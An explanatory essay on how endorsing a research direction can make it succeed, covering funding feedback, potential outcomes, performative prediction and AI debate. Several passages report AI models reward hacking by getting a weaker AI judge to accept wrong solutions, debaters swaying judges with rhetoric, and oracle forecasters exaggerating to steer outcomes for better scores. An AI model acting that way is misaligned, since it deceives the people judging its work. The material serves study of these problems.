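# Self-fulfilling evaluation of research directions: when winning the argument brings the resources to succeed

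## How endorsing a research direction can make it succeed

An evaluation is self-fulfilling when a judgment helps cause the result later used to test it. This can easily happen in research funding, because a research direction (a line of work that competes with others for money, people and computing power) usually needs a good deal of support before anyone can tell whether it works. If a funder backs a direction because it seems promising, the support makes it more likely to succeed, and any success then looks like evidence that the funder judged well.

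Suppose a funder can afford only one of two research directions, A and B, and the other will continue on a small scale. Funding would raise A's chance of success from 10% to 60% and B's from 15% to 80%.

| | Funder backs A | Funder backs B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A succeeds | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that B succeeds | 15% | 80% |

B is the better choice. With equal funding, its success rate would be 20 percentage points higher than A's, and this difference in merit is what the funder would most like to know. But suppose A has the more persuasive advocate and the funder backs A. If the two results are independent, there is then a 51% chance that A succeeds and B fails, and only a 6% chance of the reverse. Over many such decisions, an observer who compared success rates would find A ahead by 45 points, even though it would be 20 points behind with equal funding.

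Correcting the observer's mistake would require knowing B's 80%. The record doesn't include that figure because it describes what would have happened if the funder had made the other choice.

### From argument to apparent proof

The process has four steps:

1. An advocate argues that A deserves support.
2. The funder hears the arguments and endorses A, that is, decides to back it.
3. Money, people and computing power go to A, and its chance of success rises from 10% to 60%.
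4. A succeeds, and observers read the success as proof that the argument was right.

Resource feedback is the effect by which endorsement brings a research direction resources, which raise its chance of success. Funding is supposed to have this effect, since money that made no difference to a project's chances would be wasted. Observers go wrong when they credit the argument for the direction with success that the money produced. The steps form a loop, because the direction's advocate can cite that success the next time there is a budget to divide.

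The sociologist Merton (1948) named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". His best-known illustration is a parable about a sound bank in 1932. Enough depositors believe a rumour that the bank is insolvent and withdraw their savings that, by the end of the next day, it is insolvent. Merton also described the fourth step of the loop, in which "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

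Merton also described a case in which resources were withheld, which makes it closer to research funding than the bank example is. White officials in the segregated United States believed that Black people were intellectually inferior, withheld money for their schooling on that ground, and then cited the small number of Black graduates as evidence. Merton noted that Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, while a politician from the state pointed to how few Black physicians there were per head. The same loop works against B in the running example, where a careless observer would take B's 15% as confirmation that the funder was right to turn B down.

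Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, but in the research case it need not be. A's advocate may have claimed only that A would probably work if the funder paid for it, and if A's chance of success with funding is 60%, that claim is true from the first day. The looser definition in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) is more useful here. Biggs observed that it is sometimes hard to say what the "real" state of affairs was before anyone acted on a belief about it. If police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, for example, it may be unclear whether the crowd was violent to begin with. Biggs therefore wrote of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The test is whether changing the belief would change the result.

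The running example passes that test easily. Had the funder believed in B, B would have had the 80% chance and A the 10%. That record would also have looked like proof, with B ahead by 70 points although the comparative merit is 20. So an evaluation can be self-fulfilling even when the funder chose correctly, because the record overstates the merit of whichever direction got the money.

The research case also differs from the bank run, where the depositors' belief ends up true because the bank does fail. The research case involves two claims. "A will succeed" becomes much more likely to come true once the funder acts on it (in the formal theory, such a forecast is a performative prediction). "A was the better choice" was false when the advocate argued for it and stays false after A succeeds, because funding A doesn't change what B would have done with the same money. The harm comes from treating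 A's success as evidence that A was the better choice.

Biggs narrowed the problem by adding two conditions. First, the belief must cause the behaviour. He doubted that Merton's example of the schools met this condition, because the belief in inferiority may have been a rationalisation for hatred, and the officials might have withheld the money whatever they believed. Similarly, if a funder would have backed A for political reasons anyway, the argument for A did not bring it the money. Second, at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what caused what. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, and they understand that this is the reason. A funder who remembers how much the money contributed to A's success, and discounts that success accordingly, also avoids the misunderstanding.

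When President Nixon said in 1971 that he hoped his optimistic economic forecast would fulfil itself, Merton answered that the prophecies of public figures do so only if the prophet has acquired widespread credibility (quoted in Brandmayr, 2023, *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*). The loop is much easier to start in research, where one committee may control the budget, than in a national economy, where millions of people have to be convinced.

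### Why AI systems would argue for research directions

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues for a research direction to whoever allocates the resources. The first practical reason to use AI advocates is the volume of proposals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that as the cost of producing a hypothesis falls towards zero, the bottleneck in science moves to the money and equipment needed to test it. Whoever allocates those resources then has to choose among far more proposals than human reviewers can read.

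In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a system they built with some ten thousand AI agents, including a few hundred "principal investigators" that compete for a shared pool of computing power. A human announces a call for proposals with a budget, and each invited investigator may submit a proposal or decline with reasons. Three AI judges then score the proposals for method, value and boldness. At the time of writing, the investigators had submitted roughly 150 proposals, close to a hundred of them for one small call, and a few tens had won grants.

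All four steps of the loop are present there, at least in outline. An investigator's reputation comes from the success of its projects, and the designers can choose whether the judges see that reputation. If reputation does affect funding, Asaria and colleagues expect a Matthew effect, in which early success compounds regardless of merit. One remedy they propose is a lottery among proposals near the funding line. Their first results also show how hard it is to compare the merits of research directions. The AI laboratories were asked only to improve the training of language models, and they converged on one technique, which builds a large model out of a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power, but others that tested the claim do not all agree, and no outside reviewer has yet checked the papers. Even if the figure holds, it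 compares the technique with ordinary training from scratch, not with what a different direction would have achieved with the same grants.

The other part of the case for AI advocates comes from AI safety, where researchers had proposed debate between AI systems as a way to supervise work that humans cannot check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal relies on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two strong players play on from it and count the score at the end.

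Choosing a research direction seems well suited to debate because the question is complicated, experts disagree about it, and automatic scoring is of little use. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debate, uses an AI agent's social science research project as its example of work that needs this kind of supervision.

According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the broader the task, the harder it is to write an automatic reward that captures everything relevant.

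Yet debate was meant for questions with a correct answer that is hard for humans to compute and easy for the AI, the usual assumption spelled out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). No human or AI can compute that B would succeed 80% of the time. The numbers that a research programme does produce are of limited help, since judgments of direction are "not derivable from the metric being optimised", according to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a study of an automated research loop. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this limit of debate when they wrote that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debate can still expose a misreported experiment or an impossible budget in the case for A, but it cannot reveal to the judge how B would do with full funding, which is the outcome that matters most.

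### Paying for the verdict or for the outcome

Developers can reward an AI advocate in two obvious ways. The first is to reward it when the judge, in this case the funder, endorses its direction. The original debate game works this way, and some evidence supports it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI advocate brought no improvement. Results with AI judges were mixed.

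But a verdict reward pays for whatever moves the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon or extra length. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. (The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge beforehand, so an average piece of rhetoric may well do less.)

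Training can teach a model to exploit a weakness like this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to make the judge accept wrong solutions. Adding an opponent that criticised each solution largely prevented this, but only after the researchers capped the length of the criticisms. Without the cap, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

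The second candidate is an outcome-based reward, which depends on how the research turned out rather than on who won the argument. The eloquence of a proposal doesn't change the result of an experiment, so an advocate rewarded only when its direction works seems to have good reason to prefer directions that work over directions that sound good. The mathematics study is also somewhat encouraging. When Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer, the model's peak accuracy reached 77.3%, compared with 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone.

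Winning the argument for a research direction can change its outcome, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem stays the same whoever wins the argument. If A's advocate convinces the judge to fund A, it has a 60% chance of collecting its reward; otherwise the chance is 10%. The judge doesn't score the outcome but does decide which direction gets the money, so even when advocates are rewarded for outcomes, the judge's weaknesses may still affect who is rewarded.

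## What the success of a funded direction shows

Suppose A gets the money and succeeds. An observer might conclude that A was always likely to work, that the money helped, or that the funder was right to prefer A to B. Each conclusion depends on a different quantity.

### Four quantities

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the endorsed direction | A's chance with funding | 0.60 |
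| Effect of funding on it | 0.60 − 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Comparative merit | 0.80 − 0.60 | 0.20 in B's favour |
| Naive comparison | 0.60 − 0.15 | 0.45 in A's favour |

The success rate is the easiest to learn, since a funder can back many directions like A and count how many work. But it doesn't show whether A was a good choice, because it would be 0.60 whether B's chance with the same money was 0.80 or 0.30. The effect of funding on A was large, but that doesn't show the choice was good either, because the same money would have raised B's chance even more, by 0.65.

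Splitting the naive comparison (A with funding against B without it) into two parts shows why it has the wrong sign:

0.60 − 0.15 = (0.60 − 0.80) + (0.80 − 0.15) = −0.20 + 0.65 = 0.45

The −0.20 is A's true deficit against B, and the 0.65 is how much funding would have helped B. So when the funder picks the weaker direction, the naive comparison still favours it if funding would have helped the stronger direction by more than its lead. This is more likely in fields that depend more on money.

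Comparative merit is the only one of the four quantities that measures how good the funding choice was, but it ignores what the unfunded direction achieves on its small budget. A funder who cares about that too would compare the expected number of successes, which is 0.75 if A gets the money (0.60 + 0.15) and 0.90 if B does (0.80 + 0.10). Funding B is still better, by 0.15. The two measures can disagree when the stronger direction would do nearly as well without funding, but both require B's chance of success with funding, 0.80.

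### The result nobody observes

Statisticians call the results a case would have under each possible decision its potential outcomes. Research directions A and B each have two, one with funding and one without. If the funder backs only A, the record lacks A's result without funding and B's result with it, so it can't show how much funding affected A or which direction was better.

If directions like A win the argument every time, even a thousand decisions will give precise estimates of the 0.60 and the 0.15 but no estimate of the 0.80. An observer could look for other funders who did back directions like B, but those funders presumably had reasons for their choice. If the reasons were good and nobody wrote them down, the directions they backed may have been better than B to begin with.

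*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when past records are enough to show what would have happened if the same case had received a different forecast. In its model, the forecast depends on the known features of a case, and the outcome depends on both the features and the forecast. In research funding, the main feature might be the strength of a direction's early results, and the forecast might be the score that determines its budget.

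If a fixed rule turns features into forecasts, it is generally impossible to recover a forecast's effect on the outcome, because each set of features appears with only one forecast. Suppose the forecast is a score that always equals half a direction's strength, and the outcome equals the strength plus twice the score. Every outcome then equals twice the strength, and the records would look the same if the score had no effect and the outcome depended only on strength.

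Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found some ways around this. The simplest is to compare similar directions that received different scores by chance, which shows the score's effect. A funder can create such differences deliberately with a lottery. Another method works when the features determine the score in a more complicated way than they directly affect the outcome. If the score also depended on the square of a direction's strength, and we could safely assume that strength had only a linear direct effect on outcomes, any curve in the outcomes would have to come from the score.

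The most familiar way around the problem is to compare directions just above and just below a funding line. These directions are nearly alike, but only those above the line get the money, so a jump in results at the line measures the effect of funding. Applying that estimate to directions far from the line requires assuming that funding helps strong and weak directions equally.

In simulations based on US census data, adding the old forecasts as an input made a model reliable at predicting outcomes under new forecasts when one of these conditions held, but made its predictions worse when none did. This method also requires that someone recorded the forecasts at the time.

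A funder that awards hundreds of small grants could use these methods. They are much less useful to a laboratory that picks its main research direction once every few years, because it has hardly any past decisions to compare. In the model, a forecast affects only the case it is about, but when A and B compete for a single budget, a high score for A also takes money away from B.

### Shared standards and accurate forecasts

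Some directions are worth backing mainly because everyone else backs them. Suppose a field needs a common data format and has two candidates. Either would have a 90% chance of success if everyone adopted it and a 5% chance if hardly anyone did. Once the field settles on one, the naive comparison puts it 85 percentage points ahead, although its comparative merit is zero. Settling on it was still reasonable, because the field needed one format and either would do.

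King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, give a reason to treat such cases separately. They argue that when everyone involved knows a forecast will come true only because they act on it, it stops working as a forecast and becomes a step towards the result. "This format will win" then means something close to "let's all use this format". It would be a mistake to cite the format's popularity later as evidence that it was better designed. If the other format would have had a 95% chance of success had everyone adopted it, the field still lost something. Detecting that loss requires comparing the formats with the same number of users as well as the same budget.

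A forecast can also come true simply because it was accurate, and researchers who study teachers' expectations have spent decades trying to separate accuracy from influence. As King and Mertens recount the most famous experiment, from 1968, Rosenthal and Jacobson gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told teachers that it showed which pupils were about to "bloom". They had actually picked the bloomers, about 20% of the children, at random, so the labels contained no information about the children. Eight months later, the bloomers had gained significantly more on the same test than their classmates. The natural explanation is that the teachers' expectations caused the larger gains.

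Rosenthal later tried to repeat the result at a school in another part of the country and found no effect, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), which also notes that only slightly over a third of the replications counted in a 2005 review succeeded. That review, Jussim and Harber's *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005), covered 35 years of research. It concluded that self-fulfilling effects in classrooms are real but typically small, and that they may be more likely to fade than to build up, although powerful effects may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. In general, it suggested, teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because the expectations are accurate than because they fulfil themselves.

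A forecast that people believed, and that then came true, is not necessarily self-fulfilling. One useful test is to ask what would have happened if the forecaster had kept it private. Direction A would have had a 10% chance of success, so its success owes a great deal to the endorsement. Another direction might have a 60% chance with funding and 55% without, and a forecast that it would succeed would be nearly as accurate if kept private.

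The classroom findings don't show that the effect is small in research, because a funder has a much stronger way to make its expectations come true. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* describes one mechanism in classrooms, which is that teachers may give less time and attention to children they expect little of. Those children still go to school, but a research direction that loses the argument may get almost no money. Studies of grants give more direct evidence of how much difference the money makes.

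### Citations without results, and success either way

A direction can also look successful because attention has changed the measure of success. King and Mertens illustrate this with two teachers who both expect a pupil to do well. One sets harder exercises, so the pupil learns more and gets a high mark. The other teaches as before but marks the pupil's essays more generously, so the pupil gets a high mark without learning more. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key leaves little room for generous marking, so a higher score would have to come mostly from the pupil's own answers.

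Funding can raise a direction's citation counts even if the research fails. Suppose that funding brings 50 researchers into A, and each publishes two papers a year that each cite ten earlier papers on A. That adds a thousand citations a year, even if none of A's methods ever works. Anyone who measured success by citations would conclude that endorsing A had worked. Results are much harder to inflate this way if the test is set before the funding decision and run by people outside the field. But even such a test can't show whether A is better than B unless B has had the same funding.

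In the last awkward case, A would have succeeded anyway. If the funder had turned A down, A might have found another sponsor and succeeded with its money. This funder's endorsement then makes no difference to whether A succeeds, even though its grant paid for the work. King and Mertens still count the forecast of A's success as self-fulfilling, because it brought about the result. They compare it to a careless bonfire, which causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one.

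If B would also have succeeded with the money, comparative merit is zero too, and the funder did no harm by choosing A. But A's success is no evidence of good judgment, since a coin toss would have picked a direction that succeeded. Treating success as yes or no can hide a difference between the two, such as when B would have produced the same result two years sooner.

### Harmless and harmful self-fulfilment

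A medical forecast can stay accurate while harming patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model to predict who will live at least six months and treats only those patients. The model gives poor predictions to patients with fast-growing tumours because they tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

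Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Among an equal number of patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. The gap in survival between the groups was 20 points when the hospital treated everyone, and it is 40 points under the new policy, which leaves the fast-growing tumours untreated. A standard measure of the model's accuracy is the chance that it rates a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. This measure rises from 60% to about 71%, while survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls by half.

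Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if this kind of accuracy stays the same or improves once doctors act on its predictions, and harmful if some group of patients ends up worse off than before. They show that whether a model is self-fulfilling doesn't determine whether it is harmful. When a hospital starts treating only patients with good predictions, a rise in accuracy is a sign of benefit if it previously treated nobody, but a sign of harm if it previously treated everyone. These results come from a deliberately simple setup with one yes-or-no patient feature, but in simulations the harmful cases also appeared with ordinary treatment effects.

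They also examined calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the patients it gives a 60% chance of survival do survive. A model that is calibrated both before and after doctors begin to use it has made no difference to patients' outcomes, because either the treatments stayed the same or the changes had no effect. The same reasoning suggests that a funder shouldn't be pleased if its forecasts fit the results equally well whether or not it acted on them, since that would mean its money had changed nothing.

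The comparison with the period before the model came into use is too lenient a test for research funding. Backing A raises its chance of success and leaves B's unchanged, so the decision would look like a pure gain in a before-and-after comparison, which leaves out what B would have achieved with the money. For research directions, self-fulfilment is harmless if the endorsement helped the best option, or one of several equally good options, succeed, and harmful if it helped a worse option succeed instead. Backing B would be harmless in this sense, even though the record would still exaggerate B's lead.

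A funded direction's success is real if the resources improved the research itself, and inflated if attention only raised the measure of success. In the running example, A's success can be entirely real, with methods that work and that other people use, but the self-fulfilment is still harmful because B would have done better.

### Why accurate forecasts still need scrutiny

People usually investigate a forecast when it turns out to be wrong. King and Mertens describe self-fulfilling forecasts as "errors without error signals", and illustrate the problem with police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software fault has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime than they otherwise would, and after a month the forecasts look good. Another captain rotates different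 officers through those places without increasing the number on patrol. She notices that the forecasts don't match the crime figures and starts looking for a fault.

The first captain has checked the forecasts against the results, as a careful person would, and now trusts a random number generator more. She may rely on it more heavily, which will produce more apparent confirmation. A funder that checks its past endorsements against later successes can be misled in the same way.

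If a direction loses the argument, goes unfunded and shuts down, its failure doesn't show how good the direction was either. King and Mertens discuss a similar case, in which doctors use a test to predict a poor outcome for coma patients and then withdraw life support. Each patient dies, so no patient can prove the test wrong, and its unbroken record doesn't show how accurate it is.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, point out that a well-known argument in the philosophy of science does not cover this danger. According to the argument, scientists should consider what will happen if they accept a false claim, but they need not guard against the consequences of being right. That is reasonable when a forecast does not influence the facts. When it does, people can mistake its accuracy for evidence that things could not have gone differently. Zezulka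 and Genin cite Swiss employment records in which workers at high risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to benefit most. A policy of denying them places because of their high risk would help keep that risk high.

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that forecasts which shape the world place new responsibilities on the people who build, use and regulate predictive systems. A record of accurate forecasts looks much the same whether the funder picked the best direction or a worse one. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) argues that deliberately steering people with forecasts can sometimes be justified, but even someone who accepts being steered towards a good result would need other evidence to know whether the steering was good.

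Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting what would happen under each available decision. "B will probably fail" could mean that B will fail whatever the funder does, or that it will fail unless the funder backs it. "B has an 80% chance of succeeding with funding and a 15% chance without" is unambiguous and gives the funder what it needs to compare B with A.

Their proposal assumes that publishing these figures doesn't change them. That may not hold in research if a high figure for B attracts better scientists to it. Also, a funder can check only one figure in each pair against the result. A's advocate could understate B's chance of success with funding, and if A won the money, the funder would never find out.

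## Predictions that change what they predict

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued against economic forecasting in a 1928 thesis. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, recounts his argument that a forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity, which changes the outcome. Astronomers don't have this problem, because a comet doesn't react to predictions of its path. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible.

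His objection is most convincing for forecasts that defeat themselves. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted. Staff then arrange extra care, and the patient doesn't come back. The forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but the corrected forecast would cause its own reaction, and the corrections might never end.

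### A forecast that survives its own publication

Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with a study of election forecasts. They asked whether a forecast could still come true after people had heard it and reacted. They concluded that at least one such forecast exists if the response function is continuous. This function gives the true probability of an event for each forecast that someone might announce. It is continuous if a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the probability.

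The proof for a single probability can be drawn on a square. The bottom edge shows the forecast, from 0% to 100%, and the side shows the resulting probability. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The graph of the response function starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, because a probability can't be below 0%. It ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal, because a probability can't be above 100%. A graph drawn from one edge to the other without lifting the pencil must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. Each point where it does is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct once its own effect is counted.

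Funding decisions often involve jumps. Suppose direction A has a 60% chance of success with a funder's money and a 10% chance without it, and the funder pays only if the published forecast of A's success is at least 50%. Forecasts of 10% and 60% would both be accurate, so a jump doesn't always rule out an accurate forecast. But suppose the funder prefers to rescue directions that seem to be struggling, and pays only if the forecast is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a 60% chance, and any other forecast leads to a 10% chance, so no single published figure can be right.

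Economists also found limits to the 1954 result in their own field. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Where a correct forecast does exist, the 1954 theorem doesn't help anyone find it, and there may be several correct forecasts with very different consequences.

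### Stability and optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field of the same name, brought the problem into machine learning. The paper considers a model that makes forecasts about many cases, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. If the bank charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk, more of them will default. The paper's main tool is the distribution map, a rule that gives the cases and outcomes that would follow from deploying any given model.

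A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues use this idea to define two standards:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller average error on the data it produced.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each model judged on the data it would produce itself.

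Their biased-coin example shows how the two can differ, and it can be restated in terms of research. Suppose half of all research directions have promising early results and half have discouraging ones. Without any forecasts, 70% of the promising directions and 30% of the others would succeed. A published forecast attracts support or drives it away, which moves a direction's chance of success by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%.

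A forecast of 75% for a promising direction adds 5 points to its 70% chance of success, so the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 25% for a discouraging direction becomes accurate in the same way. A model that makes these forecasts is stable, and its average squared error is 0.1875 if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A bolder model that forecasts 83.3% and 16.7% moves the true chances to 76.7% and 23.3%. Every forecast is then almost 7 points off, yet the average squared error falls to 0.1833, because the bolder forecasts make the outcomes more predictable. An event with a 77% chance is a little easier to predict than one with a 75% chance.

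Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects. If a new model replaces an old one, then:

performative risk of the new model = its error on the old model's data + the change in its error when its own data replace the old

The first term covers learning, or fitting the world as it is, and the second covers steering, or changing the world to fit the forecast. In the research example, the bolder model does worse on learning alone, with an error of 0.1944 on the stable model's data compared with the 0.1875 it was meant to beat. Steering then reduces the error by 0.0111, which more than makes up the difference.

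Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues showed that this leads to a stable model when the error measure is well behaved and the data don't shift too much in response to a change in the model. For a single forecast scored by squared error, the second condition means that changing the forecast must always change the true probability by a smaller amount. In the research example, a forecaster who begins with 70% for promising directions will see 74% of them succeed, then forecast 74% and see 74.8% succeed, and so on towards 75%, with the remaining gap shrinking by four fifths each time.

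Under similar conditions, all the stable and optimal models lie close together, so retraining produces a model whose average error is nearly as low as the optimal model's. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most later research has also aimed at stability, because methods for finding the optimum need much stricter conditions.

### Why data from a stable point can't reveal a better one

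A simple way to check whether a model is stable is to deploy it, collect the data that follow, train the best model for those data, and see whether it beats the deployed one. A stable model will always pass this test, however much data anyone collects, because a model is stable by definition if no other model does better on the data that follow its deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what we already believe.

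A better model may still exist, but its advantage would appear only in the data produced by deploying it. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) therefore calls optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement". Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of one model, whereas certifying an optimum requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

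A funder who has always backed directions like A is in the same position with B's 80%. Finding that figure would take either an experiment or a good enough understanding of the distribution map to predict the result. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who can simulate the map in detail can train a nearly optimal model without real-world trials, but nobody has a simulator that good for research directions.

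The basic framework also assumes that the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This assumption fits research poorly, because people hired to work on A last year will still be working on it when the next forecast comes out. Extensions of the framework allow for such lasting effects, but these effects make it even harder to learn from the record, since the same forecast could have different effects in different years.

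### Three forecasts that all come true

The research example above had only one stable model. When the response to a forecast is stronger, there can be several, as in an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their version, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers decide whether to withdraw their savings. The same function can describe a research direction that attracts money and people when its prospects look good. If someone forecasts success with probability p, the true probability is

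f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second part of the formula is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once announced. An honest forecaster who fully understood the situation could announce any of the three, but the direction would be nine times as likely to succeed after a forecast of 90% as after a forecast of 10%.

Between the fixed points, the actual success rate is lower than some forecasts and higher than others. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and then, each year, publishes the success rate that followed the previous year's forecast. The first forecast produces a 47.6% success rate, so the second forecast is 47.6%, which produces 44.6%. After ten updates the forecast is about 12% and still falling toward 10%. If the forecaster starts at 70% instead, the forecast rises to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and after ten updates it is about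 88% and still rising toward 90%.

The forecasters follow the same procedure in the same world and correct their mistakes equally carefully. But one ends up with a direction that almost always fails and the other with one that usually succeeds, only because they started on different sides of 60%. Their records would look equally good, and each would have evidence that the direction had always been that hopeless or that promising.

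The 60% forecast is performatively stable, because the data it produces confirm it, but it isn't stable in the everyday sense. Around 60%, changing the forecast by one point moves the true probability by more than a point, so a small error grows by about 22% with each update. Errors shrink near 10% and 90%. Repeated updating would therefore almost never settle at 60%, even though an honest forecaster could announce that forecast.

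### What a reward for accuracy pays for

So far the forecasters have only followed the data. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what happens when a forecaster (a person or an AI system) knows the response function and tries to get the highest possible score. They were motivated by proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would answer questions but not act in the world. Such a system would still affect the world if its answers changed what people do.

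The usual way to reward honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best score on average when they report honestly, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. One example is the quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error. It equals twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. A 90% forecast of success scores 0.98 if the direction succeeds and −0.62 if it fails, or 0.82 on average if the true chance is 90%.

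| Forecast of success | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

Among the three honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well and 60% scores much worse. The forecaster scores higher by making the outcome predictable, whether that outcome is success or failure. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that under any strictly proper rule (one under which honesty always scores strictly higher when the forecast has no influence), a fixed point between two others can't score highest of the three. An asymmetric rule could break the tie between 10% and 90%, but the forecaster would still have a reason to prefer one future over another.

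The same preference would matter to the funder who backs A only if the forecast is at least 50%. The forecasts that come true are 10% and 60%, and their expected scores are 0.82 and 0.52. A forecaster paid for accuracy would do better by talking the funder out of A. The same is true of B taken on its own, since a correct forecast of 15% scores 0.745 and a correct forecast of 80% scores 0.68. (Later sections deal with payment rules designed for advice that selects an action.)

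The table's last row is more worrying because its forecast is also false. By announcing certain success, the forecaster raises the true chance to 94.6% and scores higher than with any honest forecast, even though the announced figure is more than 5 percentage points too high. Under the logarithmic score, a proper rule that corresponds to the usual training objective of language models, the penalty for a failure after a 100% forecast would be infinite. That would reduce the exaggeration but not eliminate it, since the highest-scoring forecast under that rule is about 97%, when the true chance is about 94%.

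A forecaster whose honest forecast is 90% can improve their expected score by exaggerating slightly. A proper scoring rule is flat around the true probability, so a tiny error lowers the expected score by almost nothing. But the exaggeration also moves the true probability towards certainty, which raises the expected score roughly in proportion to the size of the exaggeration. Announcing 91% instead of 90% raises the true chance to about 90.6% and the expected score from 0.82 to 0.83. The incentive to exaggerate disappears only in special cases, such as when a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event.

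Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this result. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response functions for which the only honest forecast does not get the highest expected score, even when a shift in the forecast produces a smaller shift in the outcome's probability. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and highest-scoring in expectation.

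### How large the error can be

A forecaster with little influence has little to gain from exaggerating, so the resulting error is limited. Under the quadratic score, for an event that either happens or doesn't, the gap between the forecast with the best expected score and the true chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. If moving the forecast by 10 points moves the true chance by at most 2, the influence is one fifth, and the error can never exceed 10 points because no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%. In the earlier example of promising directions, the influence was also one fifth and the optimal forecast was 33.3 points from 50%, so the limit was 6.7 points, and the error equalled it.

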